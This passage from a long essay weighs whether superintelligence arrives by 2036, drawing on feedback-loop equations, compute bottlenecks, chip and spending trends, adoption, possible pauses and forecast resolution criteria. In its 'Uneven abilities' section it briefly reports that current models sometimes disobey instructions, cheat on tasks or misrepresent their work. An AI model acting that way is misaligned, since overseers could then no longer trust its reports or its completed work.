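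The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which makes them cautious in one respect. They could still be too optimistic if the recent pace is temporary. With the labor method, people may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), an August version of that method, the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, so a worker's speed would go from 1.5 times the unaided rate to 2, then 3, then 5.

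For uplift per ECI point, the December date comes from accepting workers' estimates as given. The July date comes from assuming that AI gave no meaningful speed-up until twelve months ago, so that all of the gain has come since then and the trend is steeper.

Lifland and colleagues get a date from Davidson's model by reasoning that SAR must come before the superintelligence the model predicts. The model assumes that AI can keep improving itself through software alone, so it cannot be evidence for that claim.

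The filtered simulation is the most complete of the six, since it includes the effect of automation on later progress. Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model many times with different settings and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. They derived that factor from METR's figures. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7. Very few of the original runs had predicted that large a speedup by then, which means the February date comes from a small and unusual group. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because the remaining runs accelerate more slowly.

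The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's assessment of the company. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, that one error makes several of the dates too early.

### Whether faster research keeps accelerating

Once AI can do all of the research, the size of a company's research workforce depends on its computing power and how efficiently its AI runs. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer already has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least several million top human researchers, if expert-level AI needs about as much compute to run as today's systems. Leading developers currently employ thousands of researchers. The AI workforce then produces better software, which makes the workforce larger or more skilled, and the cycle repeats.

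New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A standard model from the economics of innovation, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI, includes both forces:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software, L is the amount of research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast, and if λ is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same number of researchers make progress only 71% as fast after the level of software has doubled.

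While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. When AI does all of it on a fixed amount of hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β (unrelated to the interest rate in the previous section). As software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

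Suppose AI has just taken over the research, and the first doubling of software takes four months. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r is 1.5. Each doubling then raises the growth rate by 19%, so the next one takes 16% less time. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.67, and each doubling takes 19% longer than the last.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2 months | 8 months |
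| Tenth doubling | 0.8 months | 19 months |
| All ten doublings | 21 months | 98 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In the accelerating case, the larger thousandfold gain takes less than two years.

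In the fading case, superintelligence arrives about eight years after AI takes over the research. If that happens by late 2028, superintelligence could still arrive by the end of 2036. So a value of r below 1 would rule out a sudden explosion, but not superintelligence within ten years.

When r is above 1, the equation eventually gives an infinite level of software, after about 25 months in the example. This is impossible, so λ or β has to change before then. Superintelligence arrives this way only if r stays high enough for long enough, and past data can't show how long it will stay there.

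Researchers estimate r from historical data. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the equation holds only if λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software. The ratio r is therefore the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software doubles every nine months and effort every twelve, r is 1.33. A 700-fold gain in seven years is a doubling about every nine months, so r was above 1 over that period if research effort took longer than that to double.

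In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) made this comparison for several areas of AI and computer science, using the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort. They concluded that software had probably grown faster than effort, which puts r above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

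But Ho and Whitfill caution in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that their estimates are too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below 1, and that their measures of research effort and software progress are poor. If research effort has to include growing amounts of compute for experiments as well as labor, adding AI researchers would speed up progress less than the equation predicts.

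Cunningham and colleagues study the loop as it works today, with people still doing part of the research. They calculate that progress would accelerate without outside help only if each one-point rise in the ECI made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been 9% since companies began using coding agents. They conclude that AI has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration, but that the gain per point has been increasing.

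They published in September, before METR's assessment. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) used that assessment to reconsider each stage of the loop. He now thinks gains in AI capability add much more research labor than he had believed. He changed his mind less about how much that labor can speed up progress without more compute. METR's results are evidence against the view that extra labor barely helps, but they don't show whether compute would become a serious limit once progress is several times faster than today. Davidson considers an accelerating loop more likely than before, but thinks it "could still go either way".

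### Why AI research might go the way of mathematics

The argument so far assumes that AI will become good enough to do all of the research. Patel recently became convinced that it will, mainly because of what happened in mathematics. He forecasts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. That corresponds to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is short of superintelligence.

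In 2023 the leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely do high-school competition problems, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Patel says progress has been this fast because computers can check mathematical answers, which lets a model attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed, without a person judging each one.

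Patel argues that AI research has similar measures of success. One is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers already use it to compare training methods. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he suggests others that would work for any kind of AI, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

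Mathematicians often complain that AI proves things without asking deep questions. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, and a long list of settled conjectures may not help them much, but an AI company benefits from any change that makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody knows why it works. He also cites a friend, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining existing ideas. If so, a tireless system that can draw on the whole literature might find many more useful combinations.

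The 2026 results support Patel on one important point, that AI can make major discoveries without being good at everything a researcher does. He also cites hundreds of important results on problems that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had spent decades trying to solve. Work like this is easier when answers are easy to check, because a system can try many problems and quickly discard its failures.

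A failed attempt can take much more time and computing power in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but a company may have to train a large model for months to find out whether a new training method works at full scale. Researchers can test many ideas on small models first, and the comparison with mathematics is strongest for ideas whose small-scale results hold up at larger scale. Nobody has published good figures on how many ideas pass that test.

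The AI researcher Cindy Wu also objected that much of the work of building AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel accepts that data and measures are a big part of progress, but thinks that AI can produce those too. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering and from generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without experts in law or medicine. This answers part of Wu's objection, but METR's failed attempt to get useful evaluations out of AI suggests that the rest still holds, because designing a good evaluation is the kind of work she describes.

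The final step in the argument is from AI research to general ability. Patel points out that AI breakthroughs have tended to be useful beyond the tasks they were developed for. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. They used school mathematics and simple programming to develop reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and people now use these models for many other things. Patel admits that today's models are still worse than people at most work, and says GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But it is better than GPT-3 at basically everything, and he expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as separates those two models.

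Cunningham and colleagues warn that this might not happen. In their model, narrow capabilities, such as making training code more efficient, can improve quickly while the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy barely improve. Chan and colleagues expect the difference to depend partly on feedback. An AI can test a change to its own training on a computer, but in biology it may have to wait for laboratory experiments. The past examples support Patel's view, since work on narrow problems has repeatedly produced general methods. They are weaker evidence about tasks where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, and Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to be far better than people at most of those tasks too.

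### Ten more years of ordinary progress

Superintelligence might arrive by the end of 2036 even if AI never speeds up its own development. At the average rate from 2019 to 2026, algorithms would become about 11,600 times as efficient over ten years. That is 1.4 times as many doublings as in the seven years that began with GPT-2.

Growth in computing power may slow. If computing power contributed half of past progress and its growth rate halved, the next decade would still bring slightly more total progress than the seven years from 2019 to 2026. That period began with a model that struggled to write a coherent page and ended with systems that solve famous open problems. Another advance of that size could plausibly produce superintelligence, although no one knows how many doublings that would take.

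Time horizons give another rough sense of scale. The superintelligence described by Genewein and colleagues can outperform tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. If 20,000 experts are enough, they would do 200,000 years of work in that time. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would reach that length in early 2034 at the current pace, and in late 2040 at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. The older pace is the better guide to progress without a feedback loop, because AI may already have caused part of the recent speed-up. At that pace, the horizon would be around 2,000 working years at the end of 2036.

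These dates extrapolate time horizons far beyond any that METR has tested. A time horizon describes tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time, while Genewein and colleagues require reliable success. This difference makes the dates too early. But large teams waste effort on coordination, so 200,000 years of their work may equal far fewer years of work by a single mind, which would make the dates too late.

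A one-time boost would fall between this slower route and an explosion. If r is below 1, automation still speeds up research for a while, but the gain fades. In an earlier version of his post, Davidson estimated that full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast, with no further acceleration. If that happened at the end of 2029 and the boost lasted, the seven years left before the deadline would bring as much progress as fourteen to twenty-one years at the old rate. The boost would have to last without ever-faster growth in computing power. On the slower route, too, past gains in algorithms may be a poor guide to future ones if they depended on companies building ever-larger models.

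## Why might it take longer?

Superintelligence may not arrive by the end of 2036, even if AI is already speeding up AI research. A shortage of computing power for experiments could limit the speed-up, or AI could help mainly with work that computers can check. Growth in chips and spending could slow, and governments or companies could deliberately hold AI back. Businesses may also be slow to adopt AI, though that matters more for the effects of superintelligence than for when it arrives.

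### Experiments need computing power

The equation for the software feedback loop treated research effort as a single quantity that grows as AI takes over the work. But researchers have to test their ideas, and a larger AI workforce doesn't bring extra chips for the tests. Economists model this kind of limit with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

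F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here F is effective research effort, K is the computing power available for research, L is cognitive labor (from people and AI), and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for missing experiments. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits effective research effort.

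When σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, the formula describes a project that spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments. Making the thinking instantaneous would halve the total time, so research can never go more than twice as fast, however many AI researchers join. The ceiling is higher when σ is between 0.5 and 1. It is finite for any σ below 1, because ρ is then negative and L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows, leaving only the term for computing power.

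The table shows how fast research would go, compared with today, if cognitive labor grew and computing power stayed fixed.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

A small change in σ can determine whether superintelligence arrives within the decade. Suppose software efficiency now doubles every nine months, ideas get harder to find at the rate used earlier (β = 0.5), and an unlimited AI workforce appears tomorrow with no new chips. If speed rises in proportion to F, ten doublings of efficiency take about twelve years when σ is 0.71 and about two years when it is 0.83.

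Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies shifted their spending toward it, as they would if the two were good substitutes. This gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

The result changes completely if the input is the number of experiments near the size of a company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if labor could not replace them. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, which is impossible in this model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra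 experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, and had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training did. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate falls below 1, to 0.89, when they calculate the price of computing power differently.

Estimates from other parts of the economy imply that limited computing power would cap AI progress at between about 2 and 100 times today's speed, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson. He thinks these estimates overstate the limit, because they measure what happens when a factory hires more workers, whereas AI would supply researchers who are also smarter and faster. More efficient algorithms also let a company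 run more experiments on the same chips.

Davidson points out that over the past decade training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest models, yet algorithms kept improving. This weighs against a skeptic's possible reply that only experiments of that size matter. Davidson considers a σ between 0.83 and 1 most likely. In 2025 he gave a 10–40% chance that software alone would bring a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in under a year, despite any shortage of computing power.

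Experiments could measure σ more directly than spending data can. *TasteVal* (2026) describes one in which the AI model Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. It used computing power 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost was 53% higher. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

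Some algorithms also help only when models are large. These algorithms become more valuable as computing power grows, and an intelligence explosion on a fixed set of chips would lose that benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this counts against an explosion, but expects the effect to be small because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found so many of these algorithms because they were planning to build larger models. If their computing power stopped growing, they might look for other kinds.

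### Limits on a very large AI workforce

Even with enough chips, a company might not be able to make good use of millions of AI researchers at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

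AI research has slow steps too. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. Companies can avoid some of that wait by improving an existing model instead. Copies of a model also share its biases, so a million copies may explore fewer ideas than a million people would.

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI systems can share code and results without years of training, and they may find better ways to divide work. But the usual estimates of r, the ratio that determines whether the loop accelerates, assume companies can add researchers indefinitely. Without that assumption, an r above 1 no longer guarantees acceleration.

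*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the period when people still do part of the research. It uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks, so unfinished human work can delay the rest. In the model, an explosion requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. AI must also come to need less compute to run, fast enough for a fixed number of chips to support a growing AI workforce.

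On past trends, AI is taking over tasks at about 3.5 times the required rate, but efficiency is growing at only 1.07 times the required rate. AI's output per unit of computing power has been growing at a rate of 0.92 a year, and the research workforce at 0.86 (both in natural logarithms). When Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the limit on computing power for experiments, which would make explosions rarer.

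### Erdil's case against confidence in the loop

Ege Erdil gives a large feedback loop a 10–20% chance within three years. He argues that AI systems would have to become many factors of ten more efficient before the gains ran out, while working with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from data they generate themselves. In the debate hosted by Patel, he said the evidence was not strong enough to justify high confidence that they could do this.

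The historical record supports his caution, because AI companies made their past software gains while their supplies of chips and data were both growing quickly. No one has seen what happens to software progress when that growth stops. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed doesn't show this, since Anthropic's computing power was still growing.

Kokotajlo answered that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. After that, he expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly. This prediction is reasonable if automated research does speed up AI progress, but it doesn't show that this will happen.

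Erdil's forecast is high compared with some earlier ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress would happen in two, a threefold acceleration. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Erdil's forecast involves a much larger acceleration, of about twentyfold. However, the study dates from August 2025, before most of the recent speed-up.

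### Uneven abilities

A superintelligence has to be far better than people in virtually all domains, and today's models have very uneven abilities. They can solve famous open problems in mathematics, but Chan and colleagues report that the models sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people still have to step in. The researchers think AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general.

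Small error rates compound in long projects. If a job has twenty steps and an AI gets each one right 97% of the time, it finishes without a mistake only 54% of the time. With fifty steps, the figure is 22%. A human expert might make the same number of mistakes but catch most of them before they cause damage.

Models can also check their own work, which this arithmetic doesn't account for, and AI research needs only some of the abilities in Bostrom's definition. Uneven performance is therefore stronger evidence that AI is still well short of superintelligence than that AI can't automate the research that might lead to it.

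A second weakness is that AI models don't learn well on the job. A new employee improves over months of feedback, whereas a model relies mostly on what it learned in training, plus any notes it can keep. Patel argued for about a year and a half that this limits how useful AI is at work. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He still thinks the weakness is real, but now expects automated research to fix it.

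Cunningham and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI researchers keep raising benchmark scores but never find the breakthrough that lets models learn efficiently in new environments. But they also note that a system built only to raise those scores might find such a method by accident, and narrow progress would then quickly become broad. Current evidence doesn't settle which is more likely.

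Surpassing the best people may also be harder than catching up with average ones. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, points out in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that there is less training data from the most capable people. Once AI is better than every expert, people may not be able to produce useful examples for it. The trial-and-error training that works in mathematics avoids this problem, but only where success is easy to recognize.

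Alexander does not expect this to cause a long delay. In chess and Go, AI went from first beating professionals to beating every human in only a few years. But these games have clear winners, so they are weak evidence about fields such as business strategy, where experts can disagree for years about whether a decision was good. Alexander's median date for AI being able to do 90% of knowledge work is 2034, and he gives even odds that it will be smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of that. Adding the four years gives 2038, slightly after the deadline.

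### Learning from the physical world

Some questions require experiments on real cells, materials or machines, and faster thinking doesn't make a cell divide sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) represents research effort as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is cognitive labor and P is physical labor and equipment. The exponent of 0.7 comes from the share of research spending that goes to labor. Under this formula, a thousand times as much cognitive labor, with the same physical labor and equipment, gives about 126 times the research effort.

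This formula sets σ to 1, so effort has no ceiling. If σ is 0.71 and the weights stay the same, unlimited thinking multiplies effort by only about 20. The exponent is also a rough guess, because much of what laboratories pay people to do is physical work.

These limits apply mainly to what a superintelligence could accomplish. It could plan and interpret experiments far better than any biologist and still have to wait weeks for each result. Alexander defines superintelligence more strictly, as an AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year if it were in charge of laboratories and factories. He thinks meeting this definition might take much longer than reaching genius level, because inventors usually need to use one generation of technology before they can develop the next. His median estimate is ten years after AI can do most knowledge work. He adds that progress is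 already many times faster than in ancient times, so another large acceleration must be possible in principle.

Superintelligence itself can take longer to arrive when a skill depends on data that only the physical world can provide. Robotics is the clearest example. Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. But an AI could still count as superintelligent if the robots it controlled were clumsy, because Bostrom's definition concerns cognitive performance.

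### Chips, power and money

The total computing power of the world's AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by about 150,000. Even if a dollar bought 40% more computing power each year, spending would have to rise more than 5,000-fold. The industry cannot increase its spending that much, since it already invests, according to Chan and colleagues, a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. Growth in computing power therefore has to slow before the end of 2036, but it is uncertain when.

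Larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a site ten times the size of xAI's Colossus, which used about 300 megawatts, typically takes several years. Meta's Hyperion data center has a lead time of four to five years, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. Cunningham and colleagues cite reporting by *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028.

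Slower growth in computing power could also slow the improvement of algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) concludes that if the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of time horizons. The earlier calculation for a decade of slower growth in computing power assumed that algorithms would keep improving at the old pace. If all progress runs at half speed instead, the decade brings only as much progress as five years at the old pace.

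If the growth rate of time horizons halved at the start of 2029, they would reach 200,000 working years in about 2039, instead of early 2034 as in the earlier extrapolation.

Revenue from AI could postpone the slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues report that revenue at leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, and higher revenue pays for more chips to build better AI. But the companies still rely mostly on outside investors, who might lose patience. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarizes a report by an international panel of experts, which found that the scale of the investment is raising fears of a bubble. The panel also concluded that using ever more data and computing power is running into limits, and that developers are shifting toward models that reason for longer.

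A feedback loop in software could also make the supply of new chips less important, if it started before the shortage. This is a reason to give the next few years a higher hazard rate than the mid-2030s. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the time growth in computing power slows, its chance of arriving in each later year should be lower.

### Slow adoption and "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Narayanan recently applied this view to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now does. He thinks people skip several steps when they treat these figures as a sign of an intelligence explosion. Handing a task to AI doesn't automate the whole process that the task is part of, and automating that process doesn't guarantee faster progress.

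Narayanan's main evidence comes from software engineering. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. It is unclear whether users are better off. He expects people to keep doing the work that connects one task to another, which is hard to hand over to AI because it is hard to specify. Even if AI did every well-defined task in a job, this remaining work would prevent a sudden jump in progress. He also worries that researchers who all rely on similar models will end up with similar ideas.

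*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a bottleneck of this kind in 300 million work events at 718 companies. It compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but output rose by less than productivity did. With AI agents, the delay came from code review, because reviews took longer and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes.

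Effects on the wider economy are smaller still. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Official statistics may miss some of the benefit, since one study found people value AI chatbots at much more than they pay for them.

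Slow adoption outside the AI companies has little bearing on when superintelligence arrives. A company can build one while most offices are still learning to use older models. Alexander, for example, gives even odds that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them, but he expects it to take four years to surpass the top geniuses. Adoption does affect the arrival date indirectly, because disappointing sales would leave less money for chips.

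Narayanan's point about bottlenecks inside AI research is a more serious challenge to a ten-year forecast. If people have to review every important result, a larger AI workforce will mostly create a longer queue for review. METR's assessment suggests that this hasn't happened at Anthropic so far, since progress there sped up as AI took on more of the work. AI might also learn to review and coordinate, and one of the two conditions in Tadepalli's model is that it does so soon enough. The past trend in the length of tasks AI can complete favors the optimists. But that trend comes from well-defined tasks, and Narayanan's argument is about the work that remains after AI has taken those over.

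### A deliberate slowdown

AI companies could agree to limit the pace of development, or governments could force them to. Mowshowitz thinks both are real possibilities and would delay superintelligence. Some people close to the companies now support such measures too. Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work for AI companies, want policymakers to develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion.

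Cunningham and colleagues think political and social barriers could stop a self-sustaining acceleration even if it were technically possible. They point to the Trump administration's policy response to Anthropic's Mythos model, a departure from the administration's earlier hands-off approach.

The main obstacle to a pause is competition, since any company or country that kept going would gain a large advantage from automated research. An effective pause would probably need both the United States and China. Alexander puts the chance of a well-designed agreement at 15% if the US decides it wants a pause and approaches China. The overall chance of a pause by this route is lower, because the US might not want one. He sees some reason to hope China would agree, because it is behind and would benefit from almost anything that gives it more time. Even people who take the risks seriously disagree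 about timing, and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

A short pause would change a ten-year forecast only modestly. In the made-up distribution used earlier, superintelligence has a 46% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. If all progress stopped for three years, then resumed where it left off, there would be only seven years of progress by that date, and the probability would fall to 39%, the original figure for 2033. A real pause would probably stop only some progress, since researchers could keep improving algorithms on the chips they already had.

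Narrower rules might have a larger effect. Narayanan suggests regulating AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. He considers this more practical than regulating superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. If governments enforced such a rule everywhere, it would block the fastest route to superintelligence and leave the slower one, in which people keep directing the research.

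## What outcome would show the forecast right or wrong?

Forecasters need to agree on a test for superintelligence long before the end of 2036, because anyone who picks one afterwards will already know which side it favors. Existing tests are based on AI's performance on set tasks, whether an organization would give up its experts before its AI, a jump in economic or scientific output, or a judge's decision. All of them can be checked against the AI systems of December 2026. Those systems have proved major theorems but still can't do some ordinary jobs, so they are clearly not superintelligent, and any criterion they already meet is too weak to define superintelligence.

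### Performance on set tasks

Metaculus has a long-running question about the first general AI system. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on the play-money prediction market Manifold, gives the full wording. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, conducted in text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask it. It must also assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt, and average 90% on a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with at least 75% in each.

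Leading models already pass the exam and can probably solve the programming problems, but nobody has shown a system that does all four things. The Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still open in early December 2026, with an estimate of 15 April 2030.

Some people can do each of these tasks, so a system could pass without being better than the best humans at anything. A superintelligence could also fail if it had no robot that could assemble the car. In April 2026, a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the system that meets Metaculus's criteria will not be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI.

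The exam has also become easier to pass. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a copy from February 2026, still requires the 90% average but no longer sets a minimum score for each subject. The exam covers 57 subjects, with four choices per question, so a system could guess at random in seven subjects, answer every question in the other 50 correctly, and still average 91%.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which had 169 forecasters in 2022, used a similar question about "advanced AI". Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that this question replaced the model car task with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game that the system had to learn in at most 100 hours of play. The change removes the need for a robot, but a system could still meet the criteria without being superhuman. The median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060, and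 the median expert expected it in 2046.

In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, the Metaculus user casens (2021) set a much harder test for superintelligence. The system must be able to match or beat the best people at any task humans could do in 2021, including professional sport, cooking, psychotherapy and research worthy of a Nobel Prize. It may design robots or other AI systems to help, and it has up to seven days to acquire any ability it lacks. Today's systems fail this test by a wide margin.

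That wording is too strict because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers only cognitive performance, not physical skills such as playing football. It is also too lax because it requires only matching the best humans, while Bostrom's definition requires greatly exceeding them.

The question also counts the months from "weak AGI", which Metaculus defines in a separate question. That definition includes a Turing test of the type that would win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer takes place. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), a question about the medal alone, resolved as "ambiguous". If the weak AGI question resolved the same way, there would be no agreed date from which to count the months to superintelligence.

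In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected weak AGI in September 2027 and superintelligence about 28 months later, around January 2030. Yet their median date for the general AI system, which should be much easier to achieve, was November 2030. Adding medians is only approximate, and different people answered each question, but the forecasts still wrongly put superintelligence before the easier milestone.

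TED-AI compares AI more directly with top experts, but its definition varies. In one post, Lifland and colleagues describe it both as better than top experts at virtually all tasks and as able to automate all white-collar work. A cheap system that matched ordinary office staff might meet the second description without beating any top expert. In 2025 the AI Futures Project required only that TED-AI be "at least as good as" top experts. GPT-6 meets none of these three definitions, since it can't do a video editor's job.

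A reader of the group's blog complained that the definition is useless until someone puts a number on "virtually". The reader compared the problem to predicting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light, since reaching 99% is much harder than reaching 98%.

### Giving up the experts

A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) if it would rather keep its AI than a team of the world's best human researchers. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, a company reaches an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

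Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no company ever faces this choice. Forecasters who disagree about whether the milestone has passed therefore can't watch what would happen under each option. There may also be a long period in which losing the engineers would be a serious setback but not a disaster. One of the forecasters accepted these criticisms and replied that every alternative they had considered seemed worse.

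Someone else suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. This spending can be observed, but AI may already pass the test at some companies. At more than $7,000 a day, each of OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents would spend over $1.75 million on AI in 250 working days. OpenAI still employs researchers even though this is more than most of them earn.

A better approach would be for a company to assign similar projects at random to teams of people without AI and to AI without people, then have outsiders compare the results. Today's AI would lose on many projects, since in August it still needed close human supervision for most of Anthropic's research work.

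Even a well-run test of whether AI replaces human workers could give the wrong answer about superintelligence. AI might replace every researcher at an AI company while remaining worse than good lawyers at law or good teachers at teaching. And a hospital might keep its doctors long after AI had surpassed them, because the law requires a person to take responsibility or because patients want a human doctor.

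### Economic and scientific output

Karnofsky's standard for transformative AI, a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, is too loose for grading a forecast, because a generous judge could say that computers have already met it. By the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, the economy more than tripled between 1940 and 1965, a larger relative increase than the Industrial Revolution brought.

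A growth threshold is easier to check. In a survey after the XPT, the organizers defined transformative AI as any scenario in which the world's real GDP in a year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. World output normally grows by about 3% a year.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) uses the same percentage for the United States. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if real GDP per person in any quarter through 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, not counting the most recent year. Otherwise, the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win.

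The bet compares output with its previous peak so that recovering from a recession does not count as growth. If a recession cut output from 100 to 85 and the economy recovered to 100 within a year, growth that year would be almost 18%, although output would be no higher than before the recession. The terms specify the official data series and count only humans as population, even if statisticians someday include AI systems. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate. Later revisions do not change the result.

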